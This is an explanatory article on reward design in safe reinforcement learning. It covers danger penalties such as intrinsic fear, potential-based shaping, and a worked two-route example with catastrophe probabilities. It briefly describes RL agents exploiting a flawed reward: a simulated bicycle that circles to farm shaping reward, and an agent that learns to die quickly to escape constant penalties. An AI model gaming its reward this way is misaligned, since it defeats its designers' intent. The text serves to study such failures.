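# How danger penalties added to reward change which policies are optimal

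## Rewards, optimal policies and estimates of danger

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer's code issues after each action, and it usually measures progress on a task, such as distance covered or points scored. Some tasks involve rare disasters, such as a robot falling and breaking or a car hitting someone. Designers often try to steer the agent away from these by adding a term to the reward that depends on how dangerous the agent's situation looks. This term may only speed up learning, or it may change which behavior is best, and researchers disagree about which it should do.

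### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes the situation, including everything in it that affects what happens next. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, receives a reward and moves to a new state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending.

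A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A prize of 10 on the eighth step adds 4.78 to the return if γ = 0.9, and the full 10 if γ = 1, when there is no discounting. Because most episodes involve chance, policies are compared by their expected return. *Task return* is the expected sum of the original rewards, which the designer wrote for the task, without any danger term.

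The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state onward. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and this recursion makes small problems solvable by hand. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. If γ is below 1 or episodes always end, every process with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy. It can have several, for instance when two routes have the same expected return. Optimality depends on the reward function, so editing the reward can change the set of optimal policies even if the environment stays the same.

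### Catastrophes and the states before them

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses the example of a car with a pedestrian in the road ahead, where the agent controls only the accelerator and the brake. If the car travels at 20 meters per second and can slow down by 8 meters per second every second, it needs 25 meters to stop.

Hitting the pedestrian is the *catastrophe*, a state the designer wants the agent never to reach. When the car is 20 meters away, it will hit the pedestrian even if the agent brakes at once. This is an *irrecoverable state*, which is not yet a catastrophe but leads to one whatever the agent does. At 30 meters, the agent still has a quarter of a second in which to start braking, and if it does nothing, the car will hit the pedestrian in a second and a half. This is a *danger state*, from which a catastrophe can follow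 within a set number of steps.

At 30 meters, catastrophe can follow but is still avoidable, so a penalty there comes while the agent can act on it. At 20 meters, catastrophe must follow, so a penalty comes too late for that episode, though it may still teach the agent something about the next one. The states from which catastrophe can follow within the set number of steps don't include every state from which it must follow, because a doomed state may take longer to end in catastrophe. Thomas and colleagues rule out very long delays by assuming that catastrophe follows any irrecoverable state within a fixed number of steps. They ask the designer to list only the catastrophes, since identifying the irrecoverable states would require knowing how the system moves.

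In medicine, the decisive action can come long before the outcome that a reward function would register. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis and looked for "dead-ends", which they define separately from death itself as conditions in which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival, some of them as early as 24 hours before death. These figures come from models fitted to past records, so they are weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

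The notion of a danger state comes from Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They call a state dangerous if it can lead to a catastrophe in fewer than a threshold number of moves. Their definition also assumes, as prior knowledge, that an optimal policy rarely enters such states. It is better to keep that assumption separate, because it is a claim about the task and can be false.

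### Two routes to a goal

We use a small example throughout in which this claim is false. An agent has to reach a goal, and its only choice is between two routes at the start. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and there is no discounting.

The short route takes four steps: from the start to d1, then to d2, then to a safe state, and then to the goal. The states d1 and d2 are danger states if the set number of steps is one. Each time the agent leaves one of them, it enters a catastrophe with probability 0.01. A catastrophe ends the episode with no further negative reward, so the agent loses only the prize. The long route takes eight steps, all of them safe.

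| What happens | Probability, given the route | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, slip on leaving d1 | 0.01 | −2 |
| Short route, slip on leaving d2 | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | −3 |
| Short route, goal reached | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Long route, goal reached | 1 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

Weighting the first three returns by their probabilities gives the short route a task return of −0.02 − 0.0297 + 5.8806 ≈ 5.83, which is 3.83 more than the long route's 2.00. The probability of catastrophe on the short route is 0.01 + 0.0099 = 0.0199, or about one episode in fifty. Counting danger states gives the same figure, because the agent enters 1.99 of them per episode on average (d1 always, d2 in 99% of episodes) and has a 0.01 chance of slipping in each.

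The value recursion gives the same result, along with the values of the intermediate states. The safe state before the goal has value 10 − 1 = 9. From d2, the agent receives a reward of −1 and reaches that safe state with probability 0.99, so d2 has value 0.99 × 9 − 1 = 7.91. Similarly, d1 has value 0.99 × 7.91 − 1 = 6.83, and the start has value 6.83 − 1 = 5.83.

The task reward alone therefore favors the risky route by a wide margin. Randomizing does not help, because an agent that takes the short route with probability q has a task return of 2 + 3.83q, which is highest at q = 1. The only optimal policy is to take the short route every time and pass through danger in every episode. The agent forfeits the prize if it slips, but this risk has little effect on the task return. The short route would return 6 if slips were impossible, so a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe lowers the return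 by only 0.17, while the detour takes four extra steps.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If it is a dropped parcel, the short route is probably the right choice, and a danger term that pushed the agent onto the long one would lose 3.83 per episode for little benefit. Most people would want the agent to take the long route if the catastrophe is a death, and a danger term that left the optimal policy unchanged would then have failed. The mathematics alone cannot settle whether the optimal policy should change, because the reward table is identical in both cases.

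### Why rare catastrophes leave little signal

If the designer decides that a catastrophe is worse than the reward implies and adds a one-time penalty for reaching it, the optimal policy may now be the right one. But the agent still has to find that policy by trial and error, which is harder when catastrophes are rare. An agent that takes the short route fifty times has a 37% chance of never slipping.

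An event with probability p per episode generally takes on the order of 1/p episodes to occur. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying. In the paper's experiments, a simulated humanoid that had trained for 300,000 episodes fell about once every 110,000 episodes.

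Learning from the charge scales in the same way. Many algorithms improve a policy by sampling episodes, multiplying each episode's reward by a direction in which the policy could change, and averaging the results. If the reward is nonzero only in a fraction p of episodes, the average is proportional to p, while the typical size of a sample (its root mean square) is proportional to √p. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most √p, and the number of episodes needed to tell which way to adjust the policy grows as 1/p. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) contains a proof of this for rare successes, with episodes drawn from a fixed starting policy. The proof doesn't depend on the sign of the reward, so it also covers a rare penalty. On the short route, √p is 0.14. A larger charge doesn't raise this limit, because it multiplies signal and noise equally;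 it can only make the charge stand out more from the ordinary rewards.

Often the agent learns nothing from a failure except that the episode stopped. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes this as a one-bit failure signal, typical of tasks in which a fall or collision ends the run, and the two-route example has the same structure. Success can also be uninformative. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), the reward for meeting the safety specification arrives only at the final moment, and only if the system has reached its target, which can make learning slow or unstable. The experimenters therefore trained first for the highest possible chance of reaching the target safely and added the other costs afterwards. The resulting routes were conservative, possibly because of that ordering.

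Neural networks add a further difficulty because a policy that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops generating examples of it. Lipton and colleagues point out that catastrophic states then shrink to a negligible share of the training data, and the network may forget what it learned about their danger. An agent that stored a separate value for every state would not have this problem, but realistic tasks have far too many states.

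This is why penalizing danger states instead is appealing. On the short route, the agent slips 0.0199 times per episode but enters danger states 1.99 times, so a penalty for entering them applies a hundred times as often as a penalty for the catastrophe. The designer can mark these states in a two-route example, but in larger tasks the agent needs a *danger estimate* F(s), a learned number between 0 and 1 that predicts catastrophe soon after state s. The agent has to learn this estimate from the same rare catastrophes.

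Several methods help when there are too few failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on data from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often. Random testing of the humanoid took a median of 110,000 episodes to find one failure, while testing guided by the predictor took 33. This works only if the earlier versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's weights to make rare events more common, then correct the count for the alteration. For events rarer than one in ten million, in their most verifiable settings, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use the statistics of extreme values to get more information from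 the few bad outcomes available. On a financial hedging problem, their policies behaved much like conventionally trained ones in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios.

According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), agents may also come to overestimate the risk of failure and stop exploring. The correct value of a danger estimate F depends on what it measures. If F indicates whether a state is a danger state, its correct value at d1 is 1. If F is the probability of catastrophe on the next step, its correct value there is 0.01, and any penalty based on it needs a hundred times the weight to have the same effect.

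### Three views of the added term

Kushwaha and colleagues describe the most common way of putting danger into the reward, which is to subtract a cost multiplied by a weight λ. The higher the weight, the more reward the agent gives up to avoid the cost. There are three main views of what a danger term should achieve.

- The agent should pay for entering danger states, as in the "intrinsic fear" method of Lipton and colleagues, even though a high enough price would move the optimum from the short route to the long one.
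- The term should guide learning and leave the optimal policies as they were, which potential-based shaping achieves by rewarding changes in a number attached to each state, so that the short route stays optimal.
- The penalty should be large enough to make every optimal policy safe, a threshold that Thomas and colleagues derive for worlds without chance, and in the example this would mean taking the long route.

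## The case for penalizing states that come before a catastrophe

The best-known argument for penalizing an agent when it enters dangerous states comes from Lipton and colleagues, who published their intrinsic-fear method in 2016 and revised it in 2018. They argue that a network may forget a catastrophe once the agent avoids it. They therefore train a second network on a permanent set of dangerous examples and use its warnings to lower the agent's reward.

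### How a Q-network forgets

The method builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. After a move from s to s' with reward r, the training procedure computes a target, r + γ max Q(s', a'), where the maximum is over the next actions a'. It then adjusts the network's weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to that target.

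The training examples come from a replay buffer, a store of past moves from which the procedure draws random batches. Many buffers keep only recent moves, so a catastrophe drops out once the agent has avoided it for long enough. Keeping every move only delays the problem. Suppose an agent falls off a cliff 100 times in its first 10,000 moves and never again. Falls make up 1% of the buffer after 10,000 moves but only 0.01% after a million, when about one in 300 batches of 32 moves contains a fall.

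The same weights produce the estimates for all states, so training on safe states also shifts the estimates near the cliff, and almost no data remain to correct them. Eventually the agent may go over the cliff again. Lipton and colleagues call this cycle of learning and forgetting the Sisyphean curse, after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to push the same boulder uphill forever.

More recent work supports the general mechanism, though not for catastrophes specifically. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee et al., 2025) defines forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's predictions and reports it in every deep-learning setting tested, including reinforcement learning. It also cites earlier findings on "policy churn", in which a few updates change a value-based agent's preferred action in a large share of states.

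In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated the part of the effect that comes from a learner's own changing data. They collected the successful answers that language models gave during reinforcement learning, then trained fresh copies of the models on those answers, either in the original order or shuffled, so only the order could explain a difference. For each prompt, they measured how far a model's final success rate fell below its best. The average drop was larger with the original order in all six combinations of model and task. On programming problems, one Llama model's average drop was 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with shuffling. Mixing stored successes back into the ordered training reduced the drop in all six cases.

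### How the fear model works

Intrinsic fear stores failures instead. The designer supplies a catastrophe detector, a function that returns 1 in a catastrophe and 0 everywhere else, so the agent needs to recognize a catastrophe only after it has happened. A second network, the fear model, learns the danger estimate F(s). It has the same architecture as the DQN apart from its output. Training repeats four steps:

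1. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores the move in the ordinary replay buffer.
2. If the move ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states into a danger buffer, where k is the fear horizon. Earlier states go into a safe buffer. If the episode lasted fewer than k steps, all its states count as dangerous.
3. The DQN learns from a batch of stored moves, using the altered target r + γ max Q(s', a') − λF(s'). For a move into a terminal catastrophe, the target is r − λ.
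4. The fear model learns from a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0.

The last step guards against forgetting. Dangerous states make up half of the fear model's training data, however rare they have become in the agent's recent experience, so the DQN can forget the cliff and still be penalized for approaching it. Lipton and colleagues note that this works only if the fear model does not also forget. They compare the fear model to a parent who scolds a child for running with a knife, so that the child learns without anyone getting hurt.

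The penalty weight λ rises linearly from zero to its full value over a preset number of steps. Training was more stable this way, probably because an untrained fear model produces arbitrary numbers, so the full weight would at first penalize states more or less at random.

The danger labels depend on how the agent behaved when it collected them. Early in training, an agent may fall from places it could later cross safely, and the published algorithm never removes those examples from the danger buffer. The fear model may therefore keep rating a route as dangerous after the agent has learned to cross it safely.

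Lipton and colleagues do not think the penalty sacrifices task return. The first version of their paper assumes that optimal policies never enter danger states, in which case the penalty lowers the value of only suboptimal policies. The revised version allows for optimal policies that rarely enter danger states, and its two theorems bound the resulting loss of task return.

### The experiments

Lipton and colleagues designed their first test, *Adventure Seeker*, to expose the problem. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each action moves the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and the reward each turn equals the position. Going past either end is a catastrophe. A simple policy solves the game by moving right below some height and left above it. The DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it switched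 to always moving right, and the player kept dying periodically.

The fear agents used k = 5 and λ = 40, and λ reached full strength after 1,000 steps. All of them stopped dying within 14 runs. A weight of 40 is very large here because the player earns at most 1 per turn, so a single step into a state with F = 1 cancels the reward from 40 turns at the summit. But a player who stays 0.1 below the edge gives up only a tenth of the highest possible reward, whereas one who takes the safe route in the two-route example gives up almost two thirds of the task return.

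In the second test, Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it and earns 1 for each step it survives. The pole can fall to either side, and the cart can leave the screen at either end. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of catastrophes. The fear agents did far better with k = 20, which the researchers chose after a shorter horizon gave erratic results. They phased in λ over a million steps.

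They then tried three Atari games with k = 5 and λ = 0.5, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The fear agent clearly outperformed the DQN in *Asteroids*, where the player shoots asteroids and must avoid hitting them. In *Freeway*, a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road. A DQN exploring at random never scored in the few thousand episodes available, so it had no reward to learn from, while the fear agent improved rapidly. The fear penalty helped there by guiding learning, which doesn't require changing the optimal policy.

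In *Seaquest*, the player swims underwater, shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen. The fear agent scored much higher than the DQN but lost lives at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to play in which it was worth losing lives to gain points. Because the penalty did not make play safer, this game's results do not support intrinsic fear as a safety method, but they are what one would expect if the penalty was too small.

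The researchers also tried a simpler remedy for forgetting, but sampling catastrophic states more often brought no improvement over the ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needs the wider zone of danger states, though they give no figures for this comparison. A plausible explanation is that replaying a catastrophe corrects the estimate for the last move only, when it may be too late to avoid the catastrophe. Correcting the estimates for earlier states takes further training on moves that the agent has stopped making. Replay worked for Shen and colleagues, but they replayed whole successful answers and trained the model to imitate every step.

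The main comparison, between fear agents and an ordinary DQN, does not isolate the effect of penalizing earlier states, because the fear agents' target also subtracts λ for the terminal catastrophe itself. In *Adventure Seeker*, both agents lose their future rewards when they fall, but the fear agent also receives a penalty of 40. Testing a DQN with the same penalty for falling and no fear model would have shown how much the danger estimate contributed. The experiments therefore support the method as a whole better than they support the claim that penalizing earlier states is necessary.

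### What the penalty charges for

The severity of a given λ depends on the scale of F. In the two-route example, the long route becomes optimal once the expected fear penalty on the short route exceeds that route's advantage of 3.83 in task return. On that route, the agent always enters d1 and enters d2 in 99% of episodes, so the expected penalty is λ × (F(d1) + 0.99 × F(d2)). The long route has no danger states, so it incurs no penalty if F is accurate there.

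| Danger estimate | F(d1) | F(d2) | Expected penalty on the short route | Long route is optimal if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: 1 in every danger state | 1 | 1 | 1.99λ | 1.93 |
| Calibrated: true probability of catastrophe within two steps | 0.0199 | 0.01 | 0.0298λ | 128.6 |
| Inflated: result of 50/50 training | 0.668 | 0.5 | 1.163λ | 3.29 |

With the *Adventure Seeker* weight of 40, the agent would switch to the long route under the hard or the inflated estimate but stay on the short route under the calibrated one. With the Atari weight of 0.5, it would stay on the short route under all three estimates.

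A hard estimate penalizes any danger, however small. λ is then simply the penalty for one visit to a danger state, and a penalty of 1.93 equals about two steps of travel. But the agent gets almost no credit for reducing the danger. If better footing halved the chance of slipping from 0.01 to 0.005, the threshold would rise only from 1.93 to 1.96.

With a calibrated estimate, the penalty is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so halving the chance of slipping halves the penalty and raises the threshold from 128.6 to 262. Because the two-step windows overlap, some catastrophes count twice. A slip from d1 counts once, on entering d1, while a slip from d2 counts on entering both states. The expected penalty is therefore λ × (0.01 × 1 + 0.0099 × 2), or about 1.5λ per catastrophe. With a horizon of k steps, it can reach kλ per catastrophe. Over many episodes, a calibrated fear penalty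 thus lowers total reward as much as a penalty on catastrophes themselves would, but it arrives earlier and in small, regular amounts, which makes it easier to learn from.

The published algorithm produces something closer to the inflated estimate. Let p be the probability that a catastrophe follows state s within k steps, and let b be the share of all visited states that carry the danger label. Drawing half of each batch from the danger buffer makes danger labels look far more common than they are, and a network that fits those batches perfectly will learn

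F(s) = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)b].

This multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − b)/b, which is 99 if b is 1%. At d2, the odds rise from 1/99 to 1, so F(d2) = 0.5. At d1, they rise from about 0.02 to 2.01, so F(d1) = 0.668. A b of 1% is realistic for this example. An agent that always takes the short route visits an average of 3.97 states per episode before it reaches the goal or slips. If every visited state receives a label and k = 2, an average of 0.0398 of those states, or 1.0%, carry the danger label.

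With an inflated estimate, the penalty depends on how much riskier a state is than the states the agent usually visits. A state of exactly average risk gets F = 0.5, whether the average is one in ten or one in a million. The penalty therefore changes with the agent's history. If the agent moves to safer routes and the share of danger labels falls to 0.1%, F rises to 0.95 in d1 and 0.91 in d2, and the threshold drops to 2.07, close to that of the hard estimate. This helps prevent forgetting, because the penalty for returning to the short route grows the longer the agent stays away. But a weight chosen early in training may have a different effect later. Designers who want probabilities can recover them by multiplying the odds of F by b/(1 − b).

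All three thresholds leave out the extra λ that the published target subtracts at the catastrophe itself. Including it would lower them to 1.91 for the hard estimate, 77.1 for the calibrated one and 3.24 for the inflated one.

### Later versions

Several later methods also learn to predict danger but change how the prediction enters the agent's objective. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of failure after an action. The method scales the reward instead of subtracting from it. It multiplies a positive reward by 1 minus λ times the critic's estimate and a negative reward by λ times the estimate, and it gives a fixed penalty for a safety violation.

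As a side effect, scaling negative rewards this way removes them in perfectly safe states, where the estimate is zero. The first seven steps of the long route would then have zero reward, and the last would keep its reward of 10 − 1 = 9. The short route would return at most 0.9801 × 9 = 8.82. The long route is therefore optimal for any positive λ, even without the fixed charge, because time spent in safe states is no longer penalized. This calculation has no discounting, but the method uses a discount factor below 1, which restores some of the penalty for delay.

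Honari and colleagues compared their method with six others in seven simulated robot tasks and report considerably fewer violations and higher or competitive returns. One of the six used only the fixed penalty for violations, a control that the main intrinsic-fear comparison lacked. The best balance between caution and performance varied by task. A less cautious setting helped a simulated walking robot reach higher returns with fewer violations, while an ant-shaped robot needed a more cautious one.

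A fear model can also learn from examples that someone else provides, so the agent doesn't have to experience the catastrophes first. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, gave a memory network 38 short sequences of an agent approaching a fatal boundary and 38 of an agent moving elsewhere. While learning to walk to a goal, the agent received a penalty whenever its recent behavior resembled the fatal sequences closely enough to pass a threshold. Episodes lasted up to 150 steps, and death ended them without any other feedback.

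| Type of fear | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| None | 115 steps |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 steps |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 steps |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 steps |
| Older version, always active | 61 steps |

A low threshold penalizes anything that vaguely resembles the examples, so the agent keeps well away from danger, while a high threshold penalizes only close matches and allows more risk. The researchers report that the agent also reached the goal more often with the high threshold, but the average task reward was at most 0.001 in every condition, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from an optimal policy. The agents with low and middle thresholds survived longer but did not learn the task.

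The always-active version made matters worse. It compared single images with the examples and gave at least a small penalty at every step. Dying stopped the penalties, so the best policy was to die quickly. The same problem would arise in the two-route example if F had the same positive value in every state. The agent would be penalized eight times on the long route and an average of just under four times on the short one, so the penalty would make the risky short route more attractive. A model trained on balanced batches could cause this if it failed to tell the long route's safe states from average ones.

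Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, use a temporary penalty to correct underestimates of danger. Their agents maximize reward subject to a limit on expected safety cost, which they learn to predict. Choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost favors actions whose cost the network has underestimated by chance, so dangerous places look safer than they are. The method stores unsafe states in a "flashbulb memory" and adds a cost in states that resemble them. The weight of this added cost shrinks over time, and the researchers prove that the cost estimate converges to the true optimal cost under idealized conditions, including a separate stored value for every state and action.

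In simulated navigation and running tasks, this reduced violations during training while keeping rewards similar to those of other methods. Replacing the memory with a constant extra penalty gave worse results, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Evidently, both the size of the penalty and the states where it applies matter. However, the memory holds unsafe states from the previous version of the policy, so it would not retain a catastrophe that the agent had avoided for a long time. Intrinsic fear was originally meant to preserve the memory of such catastrophes.

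The most recent versions concern driving. In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticize an earlier system, FNI-RL, for attaching fear to the current state regardless of what the driver does next. A car ahead may be harmless if it continues straight but dangerous if it is about to turn. Their system predicts how the surrounding traffic will move and uses the resulting level of fear to choose between a policy for ordinary driving and one for emergencies. They report more successful trips and faster recovery from collisions than with existing methods.

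In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) define fear as a weighted sum of the predicted safety cost and the model's uncertainty, so the agent also avoids situations where the model is uncertain. They tested the method on 100 held-out traffic scenarios and on versions of them in which the other vehicles behaved more dangerously.

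| Method | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | 8.8% | 13.2% |

Average speed in dangerous traffic fell only slightly, from 8.38 to 7.94 meters per second. The results cannot be attributed to the fear penalty alone, because the system also gave control to an expert policy during training whenever fear was high and imposed a large fixed penalty for safety violations.

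Hu and colleagues' system also sets λ automatically. The designer chooses a target for average fear, and λ rises when fear is above the target and falls when it is below. With a hard estimate in the two-route example, λ would stay close to 1.93, where the two routes are equally good, and the agent would divide its episodes between them. A target of 0.5 danger visits per episode would let the agent take the short route about a quarter of the time, and the chance of catastrophe would be about one in 200 episodes.

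## The case for shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged

A fear penalty can make a different policy optimal, and if the danger estimate is poor, the new policy may be worse than the old one. Under the always-active fear model of Sanchez and colleagues, for example, the agent's optimal policy was to die quickly. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward on each move from s to s'. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975.

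### The bicycle that went in circles

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four states in a row and a goal at the end. Each move loses 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still loses 1. The agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and if it does this often enough, it earns more than it would from reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential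 that rises by 3 from each state to the next, a step back also loses that 3, for a total loss of 4. Going forward and back then loses 2, the same as without the bonus.

### Why the added terms cancel

The same cancellation proves the theorem. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. After discounting, the first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the third adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂). Each positive term cancels the negative term of the following move, so the whole sum collapses to

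γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this kind of shaping to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the path.

The agent's policy does not affect Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀ whatever the agent does. The other term is zero if every state that ends an episode has potential zero. In a task that never ends, it shrinks toward zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the policies keep their order.

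Starting the argument from an arbitrary state s gives Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Q' is the value of an action under the shaped reward. Because Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the ranking of actions stays the same in every state. Near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, which matters because trained agents rarely reach the exact optimum. For example, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best shaped return also falls 0.1 short of the best task return.

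### What the converse says

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reproduces in full. If an added term is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the term is optimal without it. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can therefore rely only on potential-based terms, though other terms may be harmless in a particular environment. The converse does not imply that every useful shaping term must be potential-based, although *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that people sometimes read it that way.

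In the two-route example, the fear penalty with a hard danger estimate and λ = 1 is not potential-based, but the short route stays optimal because the penalty reduces its 3.83 advantage by only 1.99. If the long route took six steps instead of eight, it would return 4, which is 1.83 less than the short route, and the same penalty would change the optimal policy.

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are, but a designer who knows those probabilities can also add other terms without changing the optimal policies. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the designer can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the expected reward stays the same. At d1, for instance, the designer could add 10 if the agent leaves safely and subtract 990 if it slips.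 With a slip probability of 0.01, the expected change is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 990 = 0. But if the true probability were 0.02, the expected change would be −10, and the long route would become optimal.

Designers usually know only part of how an environment behaves. They may know, for example, that a robot cannot jump across a room, but not how often its wheels slip. The original converse, that only potential-based terms are guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged, assumes that any transition might be possible. Jenner and colleagues proved that it still holds when the designer can rule some transitions out, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions might lead to them.

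### A potential built from danger

A designer can turn a danger estimate F into a potential by setting Φ(s) = −λF(s). Each move from s to s' then adds λF(s) − γλF(s') to the reward. The term −γλF(s') is the fear penalty for the state the agent enters, scaled by the discount factor γ, and λF(s) adds back the penalty for the state it leaves.

The table shows this for the two-route example with a hard estimate, no discounting and λ = 40, the weight Lipton and colleagues used in *Adventure Seeker*.

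| Episode | Added on each move | Sum | Return with and without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, goal reached | −40, 0, +40, 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Short route, slip on leaving d1 | −40, +40 | 0 | −2 |
| Short route, slip on leaving d2 | −40, 0, +40 | 0 | −3 |
| Long route, goal reached | 0 on all eight moves | 0 | 2 |

The agent loses 40 in reward when it enters d1. Moving from d1 to d2 adds no further penalty, because the two states are equally dangerous, and the agent regains the 40 when it leaves d2. It also regains the 40 if it slips into the catastrophe, because the catastrophe ends the episode and has potential zero. The agent therefore receives 40 − 1 = 39 on the move into the catastrophe.

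The theorem requires the catastrophe to have a potential of zero, so that entering it cancels the earlier penalties, even though this looks perverse. If the potential were −40 instead, each slip would in effect incur a penalty of 40, and a large enough λ would change the optimal policy. With a potential of zero, the sums in the table are zero for any λ. The short route keeps its task return of 5.83 and stays optimal, and an agent that follows it still ends about one episode in fifty in catastrophe.

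With discounting, the agent gets back a small part of the penalty before it leaves danger. If γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is −39.6 on entering d1, 0.4 on moving to d2 and 40 on leaving. The 0.4 offsets the extra step of discounting on the final 40. The agent therefore gets a small immediate reward for staying in danger, although the discounted sum is still zero.

### Whether to trust the task reward

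The main argument for keeping the optimal policies fixed is that errors in F then cannot change the goal. Suppose the danger estimate is useless and gives 0.1 in every state until the episode ends. A fear penalty would favor the short route because it ends sooner. With λ = 40, the danger potential adds nothing on moves between such states and 4 on the final move, so both routes gain 4 and the difference between them is still 3.83.

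Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested this kind of robustness on simulated robot arms. They showed pairs of images to small vision-language models, which process pictures and text, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They then trained a network on the answers to score each state, and used the score as a potential. They compared this with an earlier method that adds such a score directly to the reward. The task itself gave a reward of 1 per step once the object was in place.

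In the five tasks of the main comparison, the models answered correctly between 55% and 75% of the time, while always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. The potential sped up learning in all five tasks. Adding the score directly to the reward worked about as well in two tasks but interfered with learning in the other three, where the agent could settle on a worse policy.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with an artificial labeler whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level to open a door. When every label was wrong, the potential pointed away from the goal, and the agents tended to do worse than unshaped ones early in training. They still learned the task and eventually did better than the unshaped agents. The researchers suggest that even misdirected guidance may have made exploration more efficient. The results support the claim about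 errors but are not evidence about safety, because the potentials measured progress rather than danger.

Shaping with a danger potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged even when the task reward is wrong. If the catastrophe in the two-route example is a death, the task reward penalizes it too little, and no danger potential can correct this. The designer has to change the task reward, for instance by adding a one-time penalty P for reaching the catastrophe.

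There is a reasonable case for making the correction in P, because P is a single number that people can inspect and debate, whereas the effective size of a fear penalty depends on the scale of F, which may drift during training. Agents learn slowly from a penalty they rarely receive, and a danger potential can help them learn faster.

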